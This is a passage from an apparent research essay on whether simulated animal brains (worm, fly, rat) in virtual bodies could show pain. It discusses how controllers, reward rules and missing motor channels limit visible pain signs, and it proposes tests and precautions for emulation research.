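Kim and colleagues came closest to simulating an escape driven by neurons. They modelled 279 neurons and a flat, flexible body. Six seconds after their worm began crawling forwards, they stimulated its ALM and AVM touch neurons for two seconds, and it reversed. In a separate test, stimulating the RIV motor neurons for three seconds turned the worm by about 90 degrees while it kept moving forwards. Removing the SMDV neurons abolished the turn. Neither test showed a touch setting off the full sequence of reversal, turn and departure.

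None of this work simulated an escape from heat. Sibernetic does not model temperature, and OpenWorm's *NeuroMechanical Modeling* lists chemical and thermal gradients as future work. As with the fly on the hot plate, a modeller could activate the heat-sensing neurons directly and reduce the signal as the worm backed away.

### Few signs to separate pain from reflex

The worm has a limited repertoire, so a fairly simple body can perform nearly all of it, but the same few movements serve many purposes. Worms reverse and make omega turns while looking for food, even when nothing is harming them. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) assumes for its simulated paths that 35% of the turns after a reversal are omega turns. An emulated worm that made an omega turn after a hot stimulus might have made it anyway, so an observer would have to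 compare many trials with and without the stimulus.

The force of the movement is another possible guide. ElegansBot calculated the mechanical power, in femtowatts, that the worm produced in one escape and in one stretch of foraging that included a different deep turn.

| Stage | Escape | Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| First forward crawl | 2,094 | 3,514 |
| Reversal | 16,437 | 11,176 |
| Turn | 11,118 | 13,046 |
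| Forward crawl after the turn | 5,480 | 6,429 |

The escaping worm reversed about one and a half times as powerfully as the foraging worm, but it used less power in the turn and afterwards. There is only one film of each, so these differences could be due to chance. A powerful reversal would also be as consistent with a strong reflex as with pain.

Changes in behaviour over time would be more informative. A researcher could put food behind a repellent barrier and see whether an emulated worm crossed it more readily when hungry. Living worms do this, and the test requires only crawling and turning. BAAIWorm already senses a food gradient, so a modeller would mainly have to add the repellent and a nervous system that hunger can alter. A positive result would rule out a fixed reflex but leave open whether the worm felt anything.

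Long experiments would be much slower in Sibernetic. It advances in steps of 20 microseconds, so half an hour of repeated taps would take 90 million steps.

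## The controller between the emulated brain and the body

A simulated body with the right joints and actuators will show no sign of pain unless something carries the brain's signals to them. In a living animal, the spinal cord or nerve cord turns commands from the brain into coordinated muscle activity. Most simulations instead use a trained controller, which can usually produce only the movements that its designers rewarded or that it learned from recordings of healthy animals.

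### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that follows a taste trail to slices of banana, stops to clean imaginary dust off its antennae, and then eats. Other researchers had already built the brain model and the body. Eon connected them in a loop with four steps.

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. A separate model of the visual system also sends signals to the brain model, but Eon calls these "somewhat decorative" because they have little effect on behaviour.
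2. The brain model works out how its neurons respond. It has about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million connections, taken from the wiring of a real fly. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others.
3. Software reads the activity of a few descending neurons and translates it into simple commands, such as a walking speed. Controllers turn these commands into joint movements. The walking controller learned by imitating real flies.
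4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviours. It is probably fast enough for running away. When researchers switched on damage-sensing neurons in the abdomens of living flies, the flies sped up after about 100 milliseconds, or nearly seven exchanges. A jump is harder because the legs may finish pushing against the floor before the brain receives any feedback from the push. The push lasted only 4 milliseconds in the example in the section on flies.

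### Which behaviours have a channel

Eon compares its few descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Someone who knows the positions of these controls can predict roughly where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is reasonable for a fly looking for food, but a limp requires control of an individual leg, and a driver can't use those controls to lift one wheel off the road.

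| Behaviour | Neurons that Eon reads | Can the body respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forwards | oDN1 | Yes |
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 | Yes |
| Grooming the antennae | Antennal descending neurons | Yes |
| Feeding | MN9, a motor neuron for the mouthparts | Yes |
| Walking backwards | Not named | Not shown in the video |
| Escaping | Giant fibre | No |
| Limping, withdrawing one leg, or grooming a wound on the body | None listed | No |

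Because Eon has not yet implemented escape in the body, the fly's brain could be sending escape commands while the body walks calmly towards the banana. An observer would have to record the giant fibre's activity to find out.

This problem affects any controller that reads only part of the brain's output. If *d* is the activity of the neurons it reads, the command it sends to the body is

*u* = *g*(*d*)

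where *g* is the translation that the designers chose. Two brains with the same *d* will send the same command, even if one of them is full of damage signals. A fly has about 1,300 descending neurons, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. A controller that read 20 of them would ignore more than 98%. Some information from the others might still get through, because descending neurons influence one another.

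The existing channels could carry a few signs of pain. After the abdominal stimulation, living flies ran and then avoided the place where it happened, which requires only speed and steering. A fly with a burned antenna might also groom, but if the grooming command always starts the same routine, an observer could not tell which antenna was hurt.

Even these responses depend on numbers that Eon chose by hand, such as how much a neuron's activity changes the turning speed. If a modeller set the walking command so that ordinary activity in oDN1 already produced the top speed, that activity could double in a frightened or injured fly without making it move any faster.

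The body also lacks sensors for heat and tissue damage, so a modeller would have to activate the ends of the ascending neurons that carry damage signals into the brain.

A good walking controller can make a simulated fly look lifelike whatever sends it commands. Researchers have trained a network with a worm's wiring to make a simulated fly walk.

### How the virtual rat learned to move

Aldarondo and colleagues trained their virtual rat by imitation. They filmed seven female rats, each with electrodes implanted in its brain, moving freely in a round arena a metre wide. They hung pieces of breakfast cereal on strings to encourage the rats to move and rear. They then chose 842 five-second clips, about 70 minutes in total, of various kinds of walking, rearing and grooming.

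They removed clips in which the rat did not move, because the simulated rat might otherwise have learned to stay still. This was sensible for training, but a rat in pain often sits hunched and motionless, so the rule would also have removed many clips of this posture if there had been any.

Aldarondo and colleagues do not describe treating the rats painfully or scoring their pain. The rats had undergone surgery to implant the electrodes, so some may have been sore in early recordings, but nobody labelled any clip as showing pain.

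The network consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the poses the filmed rat is about to adopt, usually over the next tenth of a second, and compresses them into 60 numbers. The decoder combines those numbers with the current state of the simulated body and produces the joint torques. The physics engine applies the torques, and the process repeats.

After each step, the training program rewards the network for matching the film. One part of the reward is

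*r* = exp(−100 ‖*p* − *p*_ref‖²)

where *p* and *p*_ref are the horizontal positions, in metres, of the simulated and filmed rats' centres of mass. A perfect match earns 1, an error of 5 cm earns 0.78, and an error of 10 cm earns 0.37. Similar terms reward the right joint speeds, body orientation and positions of the extremities, and a small penalty discourages strong forces.

If the combined error in body positions and joint angles becomes too large, the program ends the attempt and resets the simulated rat to a recorded pose. Aldarondo and colleagues kept this rule after training, partly because the network's activity could become unpredictable in unfamiliar states. A simulated rat that started limping while copying a healthy one would earn less reward, and a severe limp could trigger a reset.

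An emulated brain would have no recording of its own future movements, so it could not use the encoder and would have to send its own signals to the decoder. Zhang and colleagues tested this in MIMIC-MJX, with an artificial network in place of the brain.

### The speed test

Zhang and colleagues first trained an encoder and decoder on the 842 clips, with the encoder passing 16 numbers to the decoder instead of 60. They then froze the decoder's weights and added a new network to supply the 16 numbers in place of the encoder. They trained this network only to make the rat move at a target speed. For comparison, they trained another network from scratch to control the actuators directly.

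The network trained from scratch reached every target speed, up to 2.0 metres per second, while the one that worked through the decoder reached only about 0.6. Both controlled the same body, so the joints and actuators could not have caused the difference. In the recordings of living rats, 0.6 metres per second was about two standard deviations above the average speed, so the decoder could move the simulated rat about as fast as the living rats had moved, but not much faster.

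The slower rat also looked much more natural. Its footfalls resembled those of living rodents, while the faster rat's gait was jittery. During training, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the decoder's information about the body, which made the decoder rely more on the 16 numbers. Adding more noise raised the top speed but made the gait less natural. A modeller could add noise to loosen the decoder's limits, but an observer might then find it harder to tell a limp from a badly controlled walk.

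Another task gives some evidence about posture. The virtual rat had to climb out of a bumpy bowl, which no rat had done in the recordings. Zhang and colleagues compared its poses with recorded ones, using the distances between 14 points on the body. In a version with position actuators, both kinds of network got the rat out, but 97.4% of its poses were within the recorded range with the decoder, compared with 0.7% with the network trained from scratch. Only three of the 14 points were on the spine, so this comparison could miss a slightly more rounded back.

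### Could the decoder limp or hunch?

These results make it doubtful that the decoder could produce a severe limp or a hunched walk, but they do not rule either out. Speed is a single quantity with a clear maximum in the recordings, whereas a limp combines several movements that healthy rats make separately, such as lifting a paw to groom and moving the left and right legs differently when turning. The decoder might be able to combine them in a new way.

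Judging by the difference between the left and right duty factors, a decoder trained on healthy rats is probably more likely to let through a slight limp than an obvious one. Suppose this difference varies from stride to stride in healthy rats with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The rats with the imitation slipped disc had a difference of about 4 points, or 1.3 standard deviations, which the decoder could probably let through. A rat that carries one hind paw throughout its walk has a difference of about 70 points, or 23 standard deviations.

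The decoder's use of the body's current state could be a problem for hunching. Healthy rats round their backs when they sit up to groom, so the decoder has probably learned to produce a rounded back in that position. It may not be able to produce one while the rat is walking, because the clips rarely or never show a rat walking with a rounded back.

In the speed test, the network trained for 300 million steps with a reward for going faster, but it still could not get past about 0.6 metres per second. An emulated brain would have no such training, so it seems unlikely to produce, by chance, a signal that causes a movement far outside the recordings. Training can miss solutions, though, and a brain might send combinations of signals that the network never sent.

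Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the experiment with limping as the task. They would reward a network for walking at 0.3 metres per second while keeping the average force on the left hind paw below 0.3 newtons, about the load on the sore paw in the earlier example. They would train one network through the frozen decoder and another from scratch. If only the network trained from scratch succeeded, the decoder would be preventing the limp, and an observer could infer very little about pain from an emulated rat's normal gait. A similar test could reward flexing the lower back by 20 degrees while walking. Neither test would need new recordings of animals.

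### Rules that discourage lying down and slouching

Controllers that learn without recordings have different limits. Bhattasali and colleagues trained Rat NCAP, their spinal-circuit controller, with simple rewards instead. To detect falls and prevent the rat from lying flat or rolling, they ended an attempt early if its trunk or upper limbs touched the ground, or if its body rolled or pitched by more than 45 degrees.

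Belly pressing, a sign of pain after abdominal surgery, would break the first of these rules and end the training attempt. An attempt lasts up to 100 steps, so a rat that lies down at step 40 earns no reward for the other 60. Over thousands of rounds, training favours controllers that keep the belly off the floor. Zhang and colleagues used similar rules in their speed test, ending an attempt if the torso dropped below 3 cm or tilted by more than 60 degrees. A rat could break the height rule just by crouching.

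Bhattasali and colleagues also trained the rat to stand still. For this task, the reward at each step was

*r* = 1 / (1 + 4(*d*/10°)²)

where *d* is the largest difference between any joint angle and its value in a standard standing pose.

| Largest difference | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 5° | 0.5 |
| 10° | 0.2 |
| 20° | 0.06 |
| 30° | 0.03 |

The reward depends only on the joint that is furthest from its standard angle. If a rat bends a single joint in its lower back by 20 degrees, it loses 94% of the reward, even if every other joint is at its standard angle. The visible hunches in the earlier example needed bends of about this size. So if an emulated brain sent this controller a speed command of zero because walking hurt, the rat would probably stop in the neutral posture of a healthy animal.

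Standing was one of six training tasks. In the other five, the rat was rewarded for staying up and moving at the right speed, so training neither encouraged a hunched or limping walk nor directly penalised it.

A modeller can easily switch these rules off before running an emulation, but the controller would keep the behaviour it had learned under them. If the rules stayed on and the program put the rat back on its feet every time it lay down, the video would show a series of short, apparently healthy walks. Researchers should therefore record why each attempt ended, since a long list of resets could be the only sign that the animal was trying to lie down.

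### Adding recordings of animals in pain

The most direct way to help an imitation-trained controller limp is to train it on recordings of limping animals. It might not need many. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the first 50 clips, about four minutes in total, produced most of the improvement on unseen clips. But those unseen clips showed the same general kinds of movement as the training clips, and each type of injury would probably need its own examples. The modeller might also have to adjust the body, just as Aldarondo and colleagues had to widen the range of their simulated rat's ankle and toe joints to help it rear.

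Building a better controller requires filming animals in pain, which is an ethical problem. One argument for doing so is that the controller might reveal suffering in emulations, which people could run in many copies. But nobody has yet emulated a rat's brain, so this benefit is too speculative to justify certain harm to living rats, especially since other laboratories already study pain for medical reasons.

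Researchers could add cameras to one of those studies without injuring any more animals. Old film would often be unsuitable, because Aldarondo and colleagues needed six cameras to track their rats in three dimensions. Researchers should not delay an animal's painkillers to get a clearer limp. Giving them on time would make the recorded behaviour milder, but that seems acceptable.

Modellers may also be able to avoid filming animals in pain. A small soft boot on one paw could make a healthy rat walk unevenly. A modeller could also edit a recording of normal walking so that one foot spends less time on the ground, then train the network to copy the edited movement. The purpose of the uneven gait would be to widen the range of movements that the decoder can produce, so it would not have to match a real injury exactly.

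Using recordings of pain creates the same risk of circularity as designing a simulated face. If designers label some clips "pain" and connect that label to the emulated damage-sensing neurons, a limp will show only that those neurons are active. To avoid this, designers could train the decoder on unlabelled recordings of healthy and lame rats. They could then fit the translation from descending neurons to the decoder's 16 numbers using only healthy behaviour, and keep the decoder and the translation fixed while simulating an injury.

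A translation fitted to healthy behaviour might not work for an injured animal. If the emulated rat limped, that would be fairly good evidence that its brain had caused the limp, but if it walked normally, the translation could have failed to convey a limp to the body.

The decoder could also keep a limp going by itself. It receives the state of the body as well as signals from the brain, and in film of a lame rat, one uneven step usually follows another. It might therefore learn that a limping rat should carry on limping. The noise that Zhang and colleagues added should reduce this effect. A modeller could test for it by starting the simulated rat in the middle of a limp and sending the decoder signals from normal walking. If the rat did not recover within a few strides, the decoder would be at least partly responsible for the limp.

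Film also doesn't show how hard each foot presses on the ground, so a controller could copy a lame rat's movements while putting too much weight on the sore paw. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding ground-force measurements to the training reward, which would be especially useful for reproducing lameness.

### Modelling the nerve cord

Modellers could instead replace the trained controller with a simulation of the nerve cord, which is most realistic for flies. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* reports that descending neurons rarely connect directly to motor neurons in the male fly's nerve cord. Most of the brain's commands must therefore pass through other neurons in the cord, and the Eon fly has none of those neurons.

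A simulated nerve cord would give each leg its own motor neurons and sensory feedback. Damage signals from one foot could then change how that leg moves, and the brain could influence each leg separately. Eon suggests adding a nerve cord to its model. The motor neurons would still need muscles or actuators to control, but researchers could check the connection between the neurons and muscles by recording from a living fly's muscles.

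The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes two studies that suggest a dedicated network in the nerve cord can make even headless flies walk. But in the abdominal stimulation experiment, headless flies kicked and groomed without ever walking in a coordinated way. A damage signal alone may not be enough to start the walking network. A good simulation of the nerve cord should reproduce both results.

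Escape may require more detailed neurons than Eon uses. *FAU Study Maps Brain Blueprint of a Fly's Split-Second Great Escape* (Galoustian, 2026) describes a map of axo-axonic connections throughout an adult fly's nerve cord, where one neuron contacts the output fibre of another and can strongly affect the signals the second neuron passes on. Eon's model treats each neuron as a single unit without separate branches, so it could not represent a connection that blocks the signal in one branch and leaves the others working. If the fly's escape depends on such connections, adding the cord's neurons in the same simplified form might produce an escape at the wrong time or none at all.

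### A map that joins the brain and nerve cord

Until recently, modellers who wanted to connect a fly's brain to its nerve cord had to combine separately collected maps. Researchers had matched only a minority of the neurons that run between the two. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, describes a single map of both parts in one adult female fly. The brain has about 140,000 neurons and the cord about 20,000. Roughly 1,800 ascending neurons run from the cord to the brain, and 1,300 descending neurons run from the brain to the cord. An earlier version of the paper calls this the first map of the whole central nervous system of an animal with limbs.

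A modeller could use this map to trace a damage signal from a leg to the brain and a command from the brain back to the same leg. The traced connections would replace many of those that Eon had to choose by hand.

The map may also show how the fly organises its response to a threat. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* explains that the researchers simulated the spread of signals through the wiring to estimate how strongly neurons influence one another. One group of neurons, which they think handles threats, includes visual, touch and hormone-releasing cells and strongly influences another group that controls walking. This connection looks like a promising route for the escape behaviour that Eon's fly lacks.

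However, the strongest influences on the neurons that control a body part usually came from sensory neurons in that same part. Connections between the brain and nerve cord were weaker. If the simulation is right, a brain emulation with a generic controller leaves out much of the circuitry that would withdraw a leg or groom a wound. Adding the nerve cord could make these behaviours possible, but the cord might produce some of them with little help from the brain.

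A model based on wiring alone may also be wrong. The neuroscientist Martha Bhattacharya, who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that anatomy might not always predict how neurons affect one another or the animal's behaviour. Researchers have found such mismatches in flies and roundworms. A modeller would still have to estimate the strength of each connection, and there are far more connections than settings in Eon's controller.

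Experiments on living flies could help catch mistakes. A modeller could activate the emulated damage-sensing neurons in the abdomen and check whether the simulated fly runs and jumps as quickly as living flies do. The modeller could then disconnect the brain and compare the simulated fly's behaviour with that of the headless flies. The test would be most convincing if the modeller had not used the experimental results to adjust the connections.

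Researchers have no comparable map of a rat or mouse, so an emulated rodent would probably still need a trained controller.

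## What a pain behaviour, or its absence, shows about an emulation

If an emulated animal's body cannot show a particular sign of pain, the absence of that sign is not evidence that the animal is comfortable. A sign that does appear is not evidence that the brain caused it if the controller would have produced the same movement whatever the brain was doing.

### How much a missing sign should change an estimate

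A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one possibility over another. For a missing grimace, it is

LR = P(no grimace | pain) / P(no grimace | no pain)

The observer multiplies the odds of pain by this ratio. In the rat grimace study described earlier, scorers reported no pain in about 21% of the pictures of rats with an inflamed paw and in about 84% of the pictures of healthy rats. The ratio is therefore 0.21/0.84, or 0.25. If a living rat has a 50% chance of being in pain, one picture without a grimace lowers that chance to 20%.

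Rat v2 has no movable face, so it will show no grimace whether or not the emulated brain is in pain. The probability of seeing no grimace is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimated probability of pain stays at 50%. An estimate of 5% or 90% based on other evidence would also stay the same.

Many bodies fall between these cases. Suppose that a body and its controller pass on a fraction *c* of the expressions that a living body would have shown, and lose the rest. If *s* is the chance that a scorer reports a grimace in a living rat in pain, and *f* is the chance of a false report in a healthy one, then

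LR = (1 − *cs*) / (1 − *cf*)

The table uses *s* = 0.79 and *f* = 0.16 from the same study, and begins at 50%.

| Fraction of expressions passed on | Likelihood ratio of no grimace | Probability of pain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 20% |

When a body passes on only half of the expressions of pain, their absence provides much less than half of the reassurance. The error also grows quickly as an observer works through a checklist. If the body cannot make three of the signs, their absence is no evidence about pain, but an observer who applied the living rat's ratio to each and treated them as independent would lower the probability of pain from 50% to about 1.5%.

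In *The Edge of Sentience*, a book on how to treat beings that may or may not be able to feel, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) accepts that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, but only after a search that would probably have found evidence if there were any. He describes Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after brain inflammation. Her carers presumed she was unconscious. When she could later use a keyboard, she described how frightening it had been when they suctioned her through the mouth, and said she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

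### The digital sphinx

*The digital sphinx* (2026) illustrates the opposite mistake. Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington released it about two weeks after Eon Systems announced its fly. In their model, which runs in a loop, a simulated fly walks with the nervous system of a roundworm.

1. Sensors in the fly's body give 148 readings of its angles and how fast they are changing. Software mixes these readings using random weights and sends them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether each neuron normally detects touch, smell or something else.
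2. The signals spread through the worm's 302 neurons. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The researchers did not train any of these connections.
3. An artificial network turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torques for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs. This network learned by trial and error, with rewards for matching the joint movements of filmed flies.

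The resulting joint angles and leg coordination were highly realistic, but Brunton and her colleagues call the model biologically meaningless because worms have no legs and all the learning took place in the artificial network. They argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring.

The journal eLife published the paper unrevised alongside three reviews. The first reviewer agreed with the warning but objected that the researchers had not tested their claim about random networks. This reviewer asked for three controls: shuffling the worm's wiring, replacing it with a random network, and replacing it with another simple system that changes over time. The reviewer also wanted a measure of how hard the walking task was, since a short stretch of regular stepping may be easy to copy.

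The other two reviewers questioned whether the model was meaningless. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the artificial network might have converted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits into steps. The paper gives some reason to doubt this, because it attributes the rhythm in the simulated neurons to sensory signals from the stepping legs. The worm's wiring may have done little more than pass those signals along. Cutting them off would show whether the worm's circuits produce any rhythm on their own.

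Outside researchers made similar points about Eon's fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that any random network connected to the body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, and said he might prefer to call the model a "digital twin" or an embodied model.

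If Brunton and her colleagues had used film of limping flies, their sphinx would probably have limped, although nothing in its worm brain represented an injured leg. A sign that a controller produces regardless of the brain is very weak evidence of pain. In the grimace example, seeing a grimace raises the probability of pain from 50% to 83%. If the controller also added a grimace to half of all pictures at random, seeing one would raise the probability only to 61%.

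But the sphinx only did what its training rewarded. It would be much more surprising if, without being trained to, it took weight off whichever leg received a damage signal. Its sensory connections are random, so a signal from the left front leg has no particular route back to that leg. A specific, appropriate and untrained response is therefore still good evidence that the brain model helps produce the behaviour.

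The third reviewer asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was useless if they had not known from the start. Anyone observing an emulated animal will have the same problem, and researchers disagree about whether to solve it by looking at behaviour or at neurons.

### Behaviour or neurons?

The argument for using behaviour as evidence is that almost everything known about animal pain comes from it. In an article carried by YFile (2023), Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews consider a robot rat that passes every behavioural test a real rat would pass. They do not think this would be enough to show that the robot can feel, but they suggest the tests might work for a neuron-by-neuron emulation.

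Birch explains the difference with what he calls the gaming problem. Engineers at Imperial College London built robotic patients that show human pain expressions when a trainee doctor presses on them. These expressions are not evidence of pain, because the engineers programmed the robots to copy them. Similarly, a language model trained on human writing can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any. An emulated rat has no information about what people find persuasive, so Birch would treat its pain behaviour as evidence of pain.

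This exemption seems right for an emulated brain but too broad if it covers the whole simulated animal. A controller trained on film of living rats has learned what a rat should look like, even though the emulated brain has not. Birch allows that some systems have the gaming problem to an intermediate degree, and an emulated brain with a trained controller is probably one.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body programmed to balance and walk can turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. The foundation would therefore judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, both during a task and when the fly is doing nothing.

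Neural readings avoid the body's limitations, but researchers would still have to know which patterns indicate pain. They would learn this mostly from living animals that were limping, guarding or grimacing at the time, so neural readings cannot entirely replace behavioural evidence. Researchers can, however, calibrate the readings in these animals and then apply them to an emulation whose body cannot show such behaviour.

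Knowing the circuit behind a behaviour can also make the behaviour seem weaker evidence of pain. Brembs (2026), in *What does sentience mean at the neural level?*, discusses a roundworm that weighs hunger against the risk of drying out. Birch counts such trade-offs as evidence of sentience, but Brembs points out that a single inhibitory synapse explains this one, and he expects neurobiologists to find more cases like it. Every circuit in an emulation can be inspected, so a sceptic could explain away each limp as the effect of particular connections. The same explanation would apply to the living rat if its circuits were equally visible, so it gives no more reason to doubt pain in the emulation than in the rat.

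### Motor neurons without a moving body

Physiologists have long recorded motor commands that produce no movement. In experiments on fictive locomotion, they paralyse an animal's muscles, or keep its spinal cord alive in a dish, and record from the nerves that would have moved the legs. The nerves to opposing muscles can still fire alternately, as they do in walking. An observer could likewise record from an emulation's motor neurons, such as the facial motor neurons discussed earlier, and a missing joint or overtrained controller could not obscure the result.

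However, the emulation has to include the motor neurons that produce the behaviour. A rat's leg motor neurons are in its spinal cord, so an emulation of the brain alone would have motor neurons for the face and jaw but none to produce a limp. A fly's leg motor neurons are in its nerve cord, and *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) simulates a wiring map that covers both the brain and the nerve cord. Leaving the network untrained also avoids the sphinx's main problem, because training can't produce behaviour that the brain is supposed to produce.

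The observer also has to know which muscle each neuron supplies. The sphinx's neurons fired in a regular rhythm while it walked, so someone looking only for a walking rhythm would have found one.

Some pain behaviours depend less on a body than others. A sudden withdrawal needs little feedback to begin, and tensed opposing muscles would show up clearly as activity in both sets of motor neurons. Limping is harder to produce without a body, because the damage signal suggested earlier for the rat's paw depends on the load on the paw. With no load, there would be no signal to cause a limp.

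Wound licking would break down too, as it would in a body without touch sensors. The missing feedback could even be harmful, because an emulated brain with no body might have something like phantom limb pain.

Recording the motor neurons while the simulated body runs would usually be better. If the motor commands specify a limp but the body walks normally, the fault is in the connection between the neurons and the body. If the body limps even though the commands to the left and right legs match, the fault is probably in the body or its controller.

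### Four tests

Researchers could use existing software to check a simulated body before relying on it. The simplest check is to fit the body to film of living animals in pain. Zhang and colleagues have fitted bodies to the movements of healthy animals, including rats walking, rearing and grooming, as well as flies, stick insects, worms and a mouse's arm. Their program handles about 400 frames a second, so an hour of tracked film takes about ten minutes.

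The program also estimates a fixed distance between each tracked point on the animal's surface and the matching point on the skeleton. If researchers estimated these distances from film of a hunched rat, the program might shift the points on the back, which would hide the simulated spine's inability to bend far enough. Researchers should estimate the distances from film of the same rat when it was healthy, then keep them fixed. If the typical error on the back was 5 mm before an injury and 12 mm during a hunch, the simulated body probably could not reach the posture.

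A second stage would test whether the actuators can produce the movement. When Zhang and colleagues ran their rat controller on three-hour recordings of living rats, about 83% of attempts lasted more than two minutes before the simulated rat strayed too far and had to start again. Researchers could train the controller on injured rats and compare the figures. The tracked points do not capture facial detail or muscle tension, so this test would miss grimacing and stiffening.

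Another test is a positive control, in which researchers stimulate the motor neurons for a behaviour and check that it appears. Kim and colleagues did this, in effect, for one movement of the worm when they stimulated the RIV neurons and the simulated animal turned. In a simulated rat without leg motor neurons, a modeller could send commands to the actuators or the controller instead. The result also gives an estimate of *c* in the earlier formula. If observers recognise 45 of 50 deliberately produced limps, *c* is about 0.9. If they recognise none, they should ignore the absence of a limp in the emulation.

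The third test, shuffling the connectome, checks whether the measured wiring matters. Researchers usually change which neurons each neuron connects to but keep its number of connections. Several such tests have given mixed results. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) found that a network controlling a simulated fly learned more efficiently with the real wiring than with rewired versions. But in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), the connectome's apparent advantage disappeared when the real and shuffled networks started from the same kind of random weights. The average error was then 0.5155 with the real wiring and 0.5172 with the shuffled wiring, a smaller difference than the variation between runs.

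Shuffling a connectome can also change more than researchers intend. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated animals that searched for food using a compressed fly connectome. In the real wiring, only 0.012% of the output from the smell neurons went straight to the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two standard shuffles raised this share to more than 10%. Adding these direct shortcuts to the real connectome improved the animals' foraging in all ten repeats, whereas rewiring the same connections without creating shortcuts made almost no difference.

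Shuffling an emulation's wiring could connect damage-sensing neurons directly to motor neurons. The simulated animal might then pull away harder than it does with the real wiring, and an observer might conclude that the shuffled brain was in more pain. Researchers should therefore keep the number of steps between sensing and movement roughly the same. They should also retrain the controller for each shuffled brain, because a controller fitted to the real wiring would give the real wiring an unfair advantage. With 19 shuffled brains for comparison, the probability that the real wiring would produce the most limping by chance is 1 in 20.

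Shuffling seems most useful for behaviours that depend on a particular circuit. The third reviewer of the sphinx suspected that a worm's wiring would be worse at imitating a fly's internal compass than at producing a rhythm. The compass is a ring of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) supports the idea that such circuits are harder to replace. Its simulated compass needed the ring layout even when the shuffle exchanged connections only between neighbouring neurons. Directing a paw to one sore spot may be more like the compass than like walking. If so, a shuffled brain should do it badly.

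The last test is to run pain-recognition software on simulated movement. Such programs already work on living animals, and the one described earlier sorted injured flies from uninjured ones. As with rendered faces, researchers should begin with simulated copies of filmed animals, because they know which of the filmed animals were injured. If the program was right 80% of the time on the film and 60% on the copies, the simulated body or its controller must have lost some of the signs.

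A program that passed would still only detect movements typical of injured animals. Neither it nor the other three tests could show whether an emulation felt anything.

### Acting before the question is settled

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, argues that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain, and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with living animals. He recommends assuming that an emulation could have any mental property the original animal has. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports his example of an emulated mouse with a pinched tail, and his advice to give such animals virtual painkillers as a precaution. These could block every damage signal without side effects, though they might not stop pain that began inside the brain.

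Birch reaches a similar conclusion without assuming so much. He calls a system a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility that it can feel, and enough evidence to design precautions. He counts mice and adult insects as candidates, but puts roundworms in a lower category for animals that need further research. If an emulated mouse or fly behaves in the ways that made the living animal a candidate, he thinks the emulation should be one too.

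A poor body could stop an emulation from meeting this condition even if its brain was accurate. Birch's rule for lab-grown human brain tissue might help, because it doesn't depend on movement. He would treat such tissue as a sentience candidate if it had a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that produced cycles of sleep and waking. Applying the same rule to a faceless or paralysed rat emulation seems reasonable.

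The journal Animal Sentience published more than twenty replies to Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), and some reject his treatment of artificial systems. Sharkey (2026), in *Artificial Sentience*, argues that only living bodies can feel, and that keeping an open mind about artificial systems could lead people to waste effort protecting ones that cannot suffer. Hansen and Olesen (2026), in *Self-maintenance and the evidence for artificial sentience*, make the more limited objection that signs of sentience that help a living animal stay alive may be less reliable in a system that does not maintain itself. Limping is one such sign, since it protects a leg while it heals, and a simulated leg has nothing to heal.

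These objections lower the probability that an emulation feels pain, but not to zero. Sharkey's worry about wasted effort is also weaker here than it would be for chatbots with a billion users, because only a few laboratories are likely to run animal emulations at first, and blocking a damage signal when an experiment doesn't need it would take them very little effort. Precautions would have a more serious downside if they stopped emulations from replacing experiments on living animals, which Birch regards as a significant opportunity. He also warns that researchers might run experiments on emulations without limit if they assumed that nobody was being hurt.

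Researchers could reduce this risk by testing the body first. Fitting the body to film and stimulating its motor neurons require no damage signal, and the motor neuron test can be done with the rest of the brain switched off. If the body fails these tests, there is no reason to simulate an injury in it. They should also limit repeated trials, because restoring a saved copy of an emulated rat after each one erases its memory of the injury but does not undo any pain it felt, so a thousand trials could mean a thousand painful episodes.
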